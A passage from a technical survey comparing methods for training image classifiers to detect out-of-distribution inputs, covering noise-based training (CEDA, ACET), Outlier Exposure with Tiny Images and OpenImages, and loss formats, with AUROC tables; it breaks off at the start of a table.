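$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{k}\, \log p_k(u)\right]$$

CEDA is the case ε = 0, and ACET uses ε = 0.3. With λ = 1, half of each batch is labelled images and half is noise.

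The second term is the logarithm of the network's top probability on the noise. Like the Outlier Exposure loss, it is lowest when every class gets the same probability, but its slope is different. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 on a noise image, the slope with respect to that class's score is 0.09 under CEDA and 0.81 under Outlier Exposure. CEDA therefore gives only a weak correction on the outliers where the network is most overconfident. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, nevertheless call the difference typically minor in practice. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) replaces the ACET loss with the uniform-target loss but keeps the name, so "ACET" does not refer to exactly the same procedure in every paper.

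Hein and colleagues made their noise in three steps.

1. For half of the noise images, take a training image and shuffle its pixels. For the other half, draw every value uniformly at random.
2. Blur the result with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation lies between 1 and 2.5 pixels.
3. Stretch the contrast so that the values again run from 0 to 1.

Shuffling keeps an image's brightness values but destroys their arrangement. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of the contrast and makes the third step necessary. The standard deviation of uniform noise drops from 0.29 to about 0.08 with the weakest blur and 0.03 with the strongest. By a rough calculation, the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels in the finished noise is between 0.003 and 0.012, close to the 0.01 assumed earlier for a photograph, so the three steps mostly remove the cue that distinguishes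 raw noise from photographs before any attack takes place.

ACET's 40 attack steps add about 40 forward and backward passes for each noise image. All networks, including the ordinary ones, were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence even on its own. Training on noise had little effect on classification error. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 8.87% for both the ordinary network and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. The largest increase was on CIFAR-100, from 31.97% to 32.74% with CEDA.

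### Results for CIFAR-10

The unseen datasets for the CIFAR-10 classifier were SVHN, CIFAR-100, the classroom photographs from LSUN, and a subset of ImageNet without classes similar to CIFAR-10's. Hein and colleagues also tested on fresh smoothed noise and on adversarial noise, which they made by attacking noise images with 200 steps at the training radius. The outlier score was always the top class probability. The table gives AUROC in percent.

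| Test set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet subset | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

Noise training greatly improved the detection of house numbers but had little effect on the detection of the three sets of photographs. With a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary network accepted 78.3% of the house numbers and the ACET network accepted 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 71.5% and 71.1%, respectively. The average top probability on CIFAR-100 images was 76.4% both with and without ACET.

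The small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect. With 10,000 in-distribution and 10,000 out-of-distribution test images, an AUROC near 85% has a standard error of about 0.3 points from sampling alone. Retraining a network adds further variation, which Hein and colleagues did not report. The changes on CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset could easily be chance. The 1.4-point drop on LSUN is larger, but a single comparison does not establish that ACET harms detection there.

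On the unattacked sets, nearly all of the benefit came from training on noise rather than from the attack. On SVHN, CEDA gained 12.8 points and ACET gained 13.1. The attack helped much more on adversarial noise, where the average top probability was 98.5% for CEDA and 11.2% for ACET. CEDA's AUROC there was 3.2%, which means that it almost always scored an attacked noise image as more in-distribution than a real CIFAR-10 image.

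ACET also helped somewhat against adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10 test images, although its training never altered a CIFAR-10 image. AUROC rose from 3.4% to 51.2%, which is still no better than guessing. For a classifier trained on SVHN, it rose from 0.4% to 77.8%. Hein and colleagues found this partly unexpected because adversarial examples, unlike the noise, lie close to real images.

### Results for SVHN, CIFAR-100 and MNIST

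The same method gave different results with other in-distribution data. The next table gives AUROC in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters.

| In-distribution data | Unseen set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 93.5 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| SVHN | LSUN classrooms | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
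| SVHN | ImageNet subset | 93.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 69.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset | 74.4 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| MNIST | EMNIST | 88.3 | 89.5 | 91.2 |
| MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The SVHN classifier improved on every unseen set, and the attack contributed a good part of the gain. Its average AUROC over the four sets rose from 93.9% with ordinary training to 96.5% with CEDA and 98.0% with ACET. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the SVHN images, it also accepted 32.4% of the classroom photographs after ordinary training, 8.4% after CEDA and 1.2% after ACET.

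The results for CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern as those for CIFAR-10, with a large gain on house numbers and a gain of less than one point on each set of photographs. The CIFAR-100 scores were all lower than the CIFAR-10 scores to begin with. Hein and colleagues suggest that a classifier with 100 classes and a high test error is often unsure about in-distribution images too, so its confidence on them overlaps more with its confidence on out-of-distribution images.

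Networks trained on MNIST separated clothing and greyscale photographs from digits almost perfectly, but letters remained difficult, partly because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. No detector can therefore reach 100% on EMNIST, however it is trained. Hein and colleagues inspected the letters a to d on which the networks were most confident, and judged the confidence justified because those letters resembled digits.

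ACET scored at least 99.2% on adversarial noise for all four training sets. CEDA reached 99.8% on MNIST without any attack in training, but only 6.2% on SVHN and 1.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 the test attack either drove the confidence on a noise image to 100% or did not raise it at all. The attack may have failed on some noise images because the network's output was so flat around them that the gradient gave it no direction to follow. If so, a different search might still find confident images inside the radius.

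### Image statistics as an explanation

Hein and colleagues briefly explain the failures by saying that confidence is harder to reduce on related tasks, where the images have more similar structure. One concrete way to describe this structure is the power spectrum, which is how much of an image's contrast comes from coarse patterns and how much from fine detail. In photographs, power typically falls with spatial frequency f roughly as 1/|f|^α. Even very simple procedures can produce images with this kind of spectrum. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) describes "dead leaves" images, which a program makes by placing circles, squares and triangles at random until they cover the canvas. These images have such a spectrum and, unlike blurred noise, also have sharp edges.

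An illustrative calculation shows where the training noise falls by comparing the power of patterns that repeat every 16 pixels with the power of those that repeat every 4.

| Type of image | Power at 16 pixels relative to 4 pixels |
|---|---|
| Raw uniform noise | 1 |
| Noise with the weakest blur | 10 |
| Photograph with α = 2 | 16 |
| Noise with the strongest blur | about 2 million |

Weakly blurred noise has nearly the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a photograph, and strongly blurred noise has almost no fine detail. SVHN images often show blurry digits on a plain background, so a CIFAR-10 network that has learned to give low confidence to images without much fine detail would also reject many SVHN images. CIFAR-100, LSUN and the ImageNet subset contain the same kinds of edges and textures as CIFAR-10, so their images will usually fall on the CIFAR-10 side of a boundary between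 CIFAR-10 and noise.

The SVHN classifier's in-distribution images are much less varied. Animals, vehicles and classrooms differ from house numbers in texture and layout, so a boundary drawn closely around house numbers can exclude them even if the detector never trained on photographs as outliers. The letters in EMNIST consist of the same pen strokes as the digits in MNIST, which would explain the small gain on EMNIST.

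The experiments confirm only that noise training helped least on the sets that look most like the in-distribution data. Hein and colleagues did not compare the datasets' spectra or measure any other distance between them. They also did not vary the blur on its own, or blur CIFAR-10 test images to see whether the network would start to reject them. Either test could show whether the network relies on fine detail.

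### Raw uniform noise in place of smoothed noise

The closest available comparison is in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019). They trained an ACET network on uniform noise at the same radius of 0.3, but don't describe any smoothing. The table compares its AUROC, in percent, with that of their ordinary network. "Other CIFAR set" means CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and vice versa.

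| Test set | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ACET on uniform noise | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, ACET on uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| Other CIFAR set | 87.3 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 77.0 |
| LSUN classrooms | 91.9 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| ImageNet subset | 87.5 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| Smoothed noise | 96.5 | 91.2 | 73.4 | 66.3 |
| Uniform noise | 96.8 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |

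Both classifiers learned to recognise uniform noise perfectly but became worse at recognising smoothed noise, so what they learned did not carry over even from one kind of noise to another. The attack did not prevent this, although a radius of 0.3 is large enough to hide the difference between neighbouring pixels.

The fall from 95.8% to 82.8% on SVHN fits the spectrum account. Raw noise has more fine detail than CIFAR-10 photographs, while SVHN's house numbers have less, so a detector that rejects excess detail will accept them. But the CIFAR-100 classifier improved by 5.8 points on SVHN, and the account does not explain why the two classifiers differ.

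The comparison with smoothed noise also does not isolate the effect of the blur. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Meinke and Hein already had an AUROC of 95.8% on SVHN, compared with 85.0% in the earlier study, a gap almost as large as the effect of training on noise. Their noise also lacks the shuffled training images that made up half of the noise in the earlier study.

Uniform noise did less harm when the in-distribution data was simpler. The MNIST classifier improved from 97.4% to 99.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 89.2% to 93.5% on EMNIST. The SVHN classifier lost 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100 but gained 0.5 on the classrooms and 0.9 on the ImageNet subset, whereas smoothed noise had improved its results on all four datasets.

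Meinke and Hein then attacked noise images within a region of a different shape. They measured distance relative to how much in-distribution images vary in each direction, so the attack could make large changes along the directions in which real images differ most. The attack used 500 steps and 50 random restarts on each of 200 noise images. The AUROC of the ACET network trained on uniform noise was 100% for MNIST but only 35.9% for CIFAR-10, 14.6% for CIFAR-100 and 5.4% for SVHN. Meinke and Hein attribute the failure to the small overlap between this region and the one used in training. The near-perfect scores on adversarial noise therefore hold for attacks like those used in training, but not necessarily for others.

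### Noise scaled beyond the valid range

Hein and colleagues also ran their rescaling test, which scaled uniform noise images until a network was 99.9% confident, on the ACET networks for MNIST and SVHN. The table gives the full results. "Confident after clipping" is the share of scaled images that still got more than 95% confidence after being clipped to valid brightness.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
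|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Confident after clipping, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Confident after clipping, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

The ACET network for MNIST comes closest to being uncertain everywhere. For one of ten classes to reach 99.9% confidence, its logit must exceed the others by about 9, and this network produces that gap only when the input is multiplied by three quadrillion. The theorem still holds for this network, but no real input could be that large.

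The CIFAR-100 results contradict the paper's general statement that ACET requires a much larger factor to reach 99.9% confidence, since the median is 9.9 for both networks. The clipped images are also easiest to compare on this dataset. At a factor of 9.9, clipping sets about 90% of the values to maximum brightness for both networks. The ordinary network was overconfident on nearly all of these images and the ACET network on none, so ACET changed the network's behaviour on valid images even though the median factor stayed the same.

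The SVHN result shows that noise training does not cover every kind of synthetic image. At a factor of 49.8, about 98% of the values are clipped to maximum brightness, so the image is almost entirely white. The ACET network was still overconfident on half of these images, although it scored 97% or more on every unseen set of photographs. Like smoothed noise, nearly white images are synthetic and contain no objects, but they look very different because they lack its full range of brightness.

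### In-distribution images with added noise

The noise-distorted images that Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier merely memorised were a different kind of outlier, made by adding Gaussian noise to in-distribution images. They report neither AUROC values nor the strength of the noise, so it is unclear how thoroughly they explored the idea.

The detector fails because every outlier in this design shows an in-distribution object, such as a cat or a truck, and only the added grain distinguishes it from an in-distribution image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, raises the mean squared difference between neighbouring pixels in a typical photograph by 0.02, from about 0.01 to 0.03. A clean photograph of an out-of-distribution object has no added grain, so the detector accepts it.

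ACET differs in that its noise images contain no in-distribution objects and are blurred to remove the grain. Its attack also adapts to the current network, whereas adding the same type of noise to every image gives the network a pattern that never changes. If the network relies on one fixed pattern to recognise noise, ACET's attack can erase that pattern in the next batch.

The attack cannot be the main reason why only one experiment succeeded, because CEDA does not use it and still reached 97.8% on SVHN. The starting images and the blur are more likely causes. The two results are also more similar than they first appear. Among the unseen sets, the CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ACET outperformed the ordinary network only on SVHN. A researcher who tested only on photographs would have concluded that training on smoothed noise did not help either.

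Hendrycks and colleagues had slightly more success with outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. In the method they tested, the generator is also trained to produce images close to the classifier's decision boundary. AUROC averaged over all their test sets rose from 88.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% for CIFAR-100. However, the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 increased from 32.3% to 37.3% at the threshold that caught 95% of the foreign images.

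### Recent work with procedural and generated outliers

Artificial outliers remain attractive because they need no outside images. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists dependence on natural outliers as a limitation of Outlier Exposure, and describes sampling diverse and representative artificial outliers as an unsolved problem. In *ARES*, Jung and Seo (2025) argue that earlier generators stay too close to the in-distribution data they imitate. Their method moves beyond the edge of the in-distribution region, then trains an energy-based discriminator on the resulting outliers.

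Other researchers use procedural patterns with more structure than blurred noise. Systems that inspect manufactured parts for defects have been trained on simulated defects made with Perlin noise, a random texture with smooth, cloud-like variation. *FractalAD* (2023) proposes using fractals instead, arguing that the Perlin-noise defects still look quite different from real ones and depend on images from a third-party dataset. The shapes of fractals change unpredictably with small changes to their formulas.

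*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses Perlin noise to create outliers for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The method uses the noise to shape artificial objects, from small bumps to large irregular structures, and inserts them into real scans. The paper argues that their variety keeps the detector from overfitting to a narrow set of outliers, but acknowledges that the insertions ignore occlusion, where near objects hide those behind them. As in the experiment with added Gaussian noise, each altered scan still contains in-distribution content. Here, however, only the inserted region counts as an outlier, so the network has to distinguish it from its surroundings. The network could still learn to recognise Perlin shapes specifically, and testing it on real foreign objects would show whether it has.

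*RODEO* (2025) combines artificial outliers with adversarial training, as ACET did, but generates the outliers from in-distribution images and negative adjectives. Given a brain scan, for example, it produces an altered scan. Such outliers share most of their image statistics with the in-distribution data, so the network has fewer easy cues than it does with smoothed noise. They also require a generator that can work with that type of image, whereas ACET's noise takes a few lines of code.

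## Experiments with tiny natural images as the outliers

Training on noise hardly changed how well a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected other photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used photographs as the outliers, without any adversarial attack. This improved detection on most unseen datasets, including CIFAR-100, where training on noise had made no difference. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement counts as transfer, because their main source of outliers, 80 Million Tiny Images, is also the source of both CIFAR datasets.

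### Outlier Exposure

For Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers with the uniform-target loss for ten epochs (passes through the labelled images). For the two CIFAR classifiers, they used tiny images as outliers, excluding the CIFAR pictures. For classifiers of larger images, they used ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection of roughly 22,000 categories.

The table gives AUROC in percent, with the top class probability as the score. Places69 contains 69 kinds of scene that are not in Places365. In Rademacher noise, each pixel value takes one of two extremes at random.

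| In-distribution data | Training outliers | Unseen set | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | SVHN | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | Textures | 88.4 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny images | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | Rademacher noise | 62.0 | 65.1 |

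For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about 80% on SVHN and Textures and by 45% on CIFAR-100. ACET, trained on smoothed noise, achieved a similar reduction on SVHN but none on CIFAR-100.

The other three rows show almost no gain, for two reasons. CIFAR-10 and Places69 are near OOD for their classifiers. The CIFAR-100 classifier is trained on buses, pickup trucks, wolves and leopards, which resemble CIFAR-10's trucks, dogs and cats. Places69 differs from Places365 only in which scenes it contains. Rademacher noise looks nothing like Tiny ImageNet, and training on natural outliers did little to help the network detect it. A detector trained on photographs can therefore still miss noise, even though most people would expect noise to be the easiest set in the table.

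### The score on larger images

After Outlier Exposure, the Tiny ImageNet network had an AUROC of only 76.5% on Gaussian noise, partly because of the score used. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored the same outputs by their cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which the training minimises on outliers, the AUROC rose to 97.1%.

A made-up example with 200 classes, as in Tiny ImageNet, shows how the two scores can disagree. Suppose the network gives image A a probability of 20% for one class and spreads the other 80% evenly over the remaining 199. It gives image B about 20% for each of five classes and one in a million for each of the rest. The usual score, the top probability, is the same for both images. The cross-entropy is 5.5 for A, close to its minimum of 5.3, and 13.5 for B. This suggests that A is an outlier and that B is a known object that is hard to tell from four others. The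 top probability leaves out more of the distribution as the number of classes grows.

According to the *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, the inventors of Outlier Exposure could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K, the standard thousand-class version of ImageNet, at 224 by 224 pixels, although it worked on Tiny ImageNet at 64 by 64. It is unclear whether the number of classes or the size of the images caused the failure.

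### Which properties of the outliers mattered

Hendrycks and colleagues varied the outliers to find out what makes a good surrogate. In one experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). AUPR combines the share of flagged images that are OOD with the share of OOD images the detector flags. It depends on how common OOD images are in the test, so it isn't comparable with AUROC. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50.

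Diversity therefore helped up to a point, and a few dozen classes were enough. But the experiment may not separate diversity from quantity. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so unless the total was held fixed, using 30 classes instead of 10 also tripled the number of images. Quantity is a less likely explanation, however, because 50,000 tiny images, less than 0.1% of the collection, worked almost as well as the larger sample that Hendrycks and colleagues normally used.

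The artificial outliers that Hendrycks and colleagues tried, GAN images and CIFAR images with added noise, did worse than tiny images.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried hard-example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that the network currently handles worst. Detection improved on the unseen sets closest to the in-distribution data and got slightly worse on noise. The hardest outliers are the ones that look most like in-distribution images, so giving them more weight leaves less of the training for noise-like inputs.

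### How unseen the test sets were

CIFAR-100 is the least clearly unseen of the test sets, because it was drawn from Tiny Images and the outliers presumably still include other pictures of its classes. The scene datasets have the same problem to a lesser degree. SVHN probably overlaps less with the outliers, since the noun searches used to build Tiny Images should have returned few close-ups of house numbers.

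Hendrycks and colleagues used uniform noise as validation data, so they could choose settings that suited it. A good result on uniform noise is therefore weaker evidence than a good result on a set not used in development.

Replacing the tiny images with photographs from elsewhere can show how much the shared source matters. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR classifiers on OpenImages, a collection of almost nine million photographs from the web, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They also evaluated the network published by Hendrycks and colleagues, which was trained on tiny images. The table compares the AUROC of each CIFAR-10 classifier with uniform-target training to that of the ordinary network from the same set-up. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

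| Test set | Ordinary network | Trained on tiny images | Ordinary network | Trained on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.9 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 98.5 |
| LSUN classrooms | 91.6 | 99.5 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | 79.4 | 99.7 | 85.7 | 99.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 78.3 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise | 87.7 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.8 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| OpenImages | 83.2 | 90.9 | 84.8 | 99.4 (same source) |
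| Tiny images | 88.0 | 98.5 (same source) | 91.3 | 92.5 |

Tiny images and OpenImages are about equally good surrogates on far OOD sets. Small differences on the classroom set mean little because it has only 300 images. On near OOD data, nearly all of the improvement disappears when the outliers come from a source other than tiny images. The gain on CIFAR-100 was 7 points with tiny images and 0.4 with OpenImages. In the other direction, a CIFAR-100 classifier gained 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 with tiny images and lost 0.2 with OpenImages.

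This could mean that the network had in effect already seen the test classes. But the shared source also makes the tiny images more like the in-distribution data in resolution, framing and processing, so the network has to tell them apart by what the pictures show. The OpenImages row favours this second explanation. Training on tiny images raised the AUROC on OpenImages by 7.7 points, even though the two share no source, while training on OpenImages raised the AUROC on tiny images by only 1.2 points. Both explanations could be partly true, and the experiment can't separate them. It is also confounded, because Bitterwolf and colleagues used stronger automatic image distortions when they trained with OpenImages than had been used to train the published networks.

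Small technical differences between the two image collections can ruin the training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if the outliers had been shrunk with a different resizing method from the in-distribution images, the discriminator reached 100% training accuracy but did not generalise to the unseen sets. Resizing leaves traces too faint to notice, and the discriminator used those instead of the images' content. Anyone who builds a new surrogate by shrinking large photographs runs this risk.

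### The outlier class against the uniform target

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried an outlier class and found it weaker than the uniform target. Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the comparison, using the same network, training schedule and outliers for every format, and found little difference. Their summary covers five settings: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with either tiny images or OpenImages as the outliers, and a set of ImageNet animals. The table gives the average share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the in-distribution images.

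| Training and score | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.8% |
| Uniform target, top class probability | 19.5% |
| Outlier class, its own probability | 19.3% |
| Outlier class, top probability among known classes | 19.6% |
| Discriminator trained jointly with the classifier | 18.9% |
| The same discriminator multiplied by class confidence | 18.4% |

The differences among the formats are negligible compared with the drop from 60.8%, and no format was best in all five settings. With tiny images, the averages for CIFAR-10 were 8.3% for the uniform target and 7.5% for the outlier class, and its classification accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network.

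The reason Hendrycks and colleagues got a different result is unknown, but the length of training may explain it. An outlier class adds a new output that the network must learn from scratch, which may take longer than a brief fine-tuning allows. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained for 100 epochs.

Averaging over all test sets hides one large effect, which has more to do with the score than with the training. The next table gives AUROC for networks trained with OpenImages. Values are means over five runs, except for the ordinary networks.

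| Score | CIFAR-10: SVHN | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: SVHN | CIFAR-100: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.5 | 89.6 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Uniform target | 98.2 | 90.1 | 89.6 | 75.5 |
| Outlier-class probability | 99.2 | 78.0 | 97.2 | 61.0 |
| Top known-class probability | 98.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 75.3 |

The outlier-class probability was the best score for detecting house numbers and by far the worst for detecting the other CIFAR dataset, where it did much worse than a network trained without outliers. Retraining changed these figures by about one point or less, so the gap is not due to chance. The same output separated CIFAR-10 from held-out OpenImages photographs with an AUROC of almost 100%.

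The ideal outputs derived earlier explain this pattern. CIFAR-100 images fall on the CIFAR-10 side of the boundary between the in-distribution data and the training outliers, and the small differences in their outlier probabilities carry little information. The top known-class probability also includes the classifier's own confidence as a factor, which still works as a detection score. This problem did not arise with tiny images as the outliers. A CIFAR-10 network's outlier-class probability had an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-100, and its top known-class probability had an AUROC of 95.0%.

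This supports the advice of Bitterwolf and colleagues to multiply the score by class confidence when nothing is known about the test-time outliers. However, doing so weakens results on far OOD data. On SVHN, the CIFAR-100 network lost almost 7 points when the score included class confidence.

A classifier trained with the uniform target cannot separate outliers from in-distribution images that fit every class equally well. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side gets the same uniform output as a poker chip used as an outlier. A classifier with an outlier class could easily tell the two apart.

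The formats also differed in an experiment where only 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images kept their class labels. Outlier Exposure could use only those 5,000, while the joint discriminator also learned from the other 45,000, because it required only that they be in-distribution. With tiny images as outliers, the discriminator accepted 16.5% of the OOD images on average, compared with 88.5% for Outlier Exposure. Classification accuracy was 82.7% for the discriminator and 41.2% for Outlier Exposure. This is not a fair comparison of the loss functions, but it is realistic for anyone with a large, mostly unlabelled dataset.

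Joint training also helped the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier that shared its inner layers with the discriminator but whose K class outputs had no target on outliers. With OpenImages as the outliers and the top class probability as the score, the CIFAR-10 network accepted 33.2% of the OOD images on average, compared with 53.0% for the ordinary network. Some of the benefit of outliers therefore comes from better features rather than from training the classifier directly to be unsure.

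### The weight on the outliers

The relative weight of the outliers mattered in practice for CIFAR-100, although with unlimited data it would only shift the threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with OpenImages and weights from 0.1 to 2, and the table shows the average share of OOD images that each detector accepted. For the outlier class, they used the score that the uniform target produces implicitly, so that the detectors differ only in their training.

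| Weight on outliers | Uniform target | Outlier class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.25 | 46.4% | 42.1% |
| 0.5 | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32.6% |

The improvement came from house numbers and noise. With the uniform target, the detector accepted 56.2% of smoothed noise at a weight of 0.1 but only 0.1% at a weight of 1. It accepted between 82% and 85% of CIFAR-10 images at every weight. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the choice of weight hardly mattered. A higher weight evidently makes the network generalize further from the outliers, but cannot give it information about near OOD images that the outliers don't contain.

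### House numbers, noise and ImageNet as outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested poor surrogates. The most informative comparison uses a yes/no discriminator trained without class labels, so class confidence cannot make up for a bad one. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. "Altered CIFAR-10" means CIFAR-10 images with a random 10% of the pixels changed.

| Test set | Uniform noise | Altered CIFAR-10 | OpenImages |
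|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 71.2 | 55.1 | 96.4 |
| LSUN classrooms | 34.7 | 66.1 | 100.0 |
| CelebA | 35.1 | 48.5 | 95.9 |
| Smoothed noise | 47.1 | 44.4 | 100.0 |
| Tiny images | 41.2 | 52.2 | 72.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3 | 47.1 | 58.6 |
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

These results give direct evidence on raw, unattacked uniform noise, which the CEDA and ACET experiments could not provide. The discriminator reached almost zero training loss within a few epochs but did worse than random guessing on five of the seven test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute its scores on the natural images to chance, because nothing in the training controls the network's output on those images. In the ideal case, an outlier class trained on uniform noise ranks images exactly as this discriminator does, so its probability would probably transfer just as badly. Multiplying that probability by class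 confidence would make the detector behave more like an ordinary classifier.

OpenImages outliers worked far better, but the discriminator still reached only 58.6% on CIFAR-100. Without class labels, it had no information about which objects were in-distribution.

House numbers also make poor outliers, even though they are natural photographs. With SVHN as the surrogate, a CIFAR-10 network's outlier-class probability had an AUROC of 100% on held-out house numbers and 99.8% on smoothed noise, but only 58.3% on uniform noise and 78.0% on OpenImages. The ordinary network reached 87.7% and 83.2% on those last two sets. At the threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the SVHN-trained detector accepted every uniform noise image. The reverse effect had appeared with ACET, where training on smoothed noise helped with house numbers. Both kinds of image lack fine detail, and a network that learns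 to reject one apparently learns to reject the other. The variety of the outliers probably matters more than whether they are photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran only one test outside the CIFAR datasets, using ImageNet animals. The test groups ImageNet's animal categories into nine broad classes, such as "dog", and uses the remaining ImageNet categories as outliers. The table gives AUROC.

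| Unseen set | Ordinary network | Uniform target | Outlier-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 91.7 | 96.7 | 96.6 |
| Aircraft | 92.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Cars | 92.5 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Smoothed noise | 98.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Uniform noise | 99.3 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The near-perfect scores on cars and aircraft are somewhat suspect because ImageNet's other categories include sports cars and airliners, so the training outliers already contained similar images. ImageNet has far fewer kinds of flower, and flowers were the hardest set. The uniform-target network still accepted 21.1% of them at the threshold that kept 95% of the animals. Training with outliers made little difference on noise, and the network with an outlier class did slightly worse than the ordinary network on both kinds. The method evidently can work on ImageNet photographs with only nine coarse classes, which is a much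 easier task than the thousand classes on which Outlier Exposure failed.

### What replaced Tiny Images

After Tiny Images was withdrawn, researchers needed another source of outliers for the CIFAR datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose OpenImages because it is a large, varied set of natural photographs and, in their judgement, contains no ethically problematic images. They concluded that Tiny Images still worked somewhat better and that researchers had yet to find an acceptable replacement that worked equally well.

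Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich kept a small part of the old collection and offer a cleaned subset of 300,000 tiny images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images that belong to CIFAR, Places or LSUN classes, as well as images with "divisive metadata". Their original filter removed only the CIFAR images themselves, so the new one makes CIFAR-100 and the scene datasets fairer tests. The subset is still six times as large as the 50,000 images that had proved sufficient. The ethical question remains for some, since the images come from a collection whose creators asked researchers to delete it.

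The documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, includes an example called *Outlier Exposure*, in which a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on the subset for ten epochs at a weight of 0.5. It reaches an AUROC of 98.7% on Textures, about one point above the original paper's result. The network was first trained on shrunken ImageNet photographs without the CIFAR-10 classes, so the pretraining may account for some of this result. The log also shows that results at a strict threshold can be unstable. From the third epoch to the fourth, AUROC fell only from 97.3% to 96.6%, but FPR95 rose from 10.7% to 18.5%.

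No filter will remove every in-distribution object from a collection this large. Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, measured how much such contamination hurts by mixing CIFAR-10 images into the cleaned subset. They set aside 25,000 CIFAR-10 images for mixing and used the other 25,000 as labelled training data. The table gives the AUROC of plain Outlier Exposure.

| Share of real outliers among the "outliers" | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
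|---|---|---|---|
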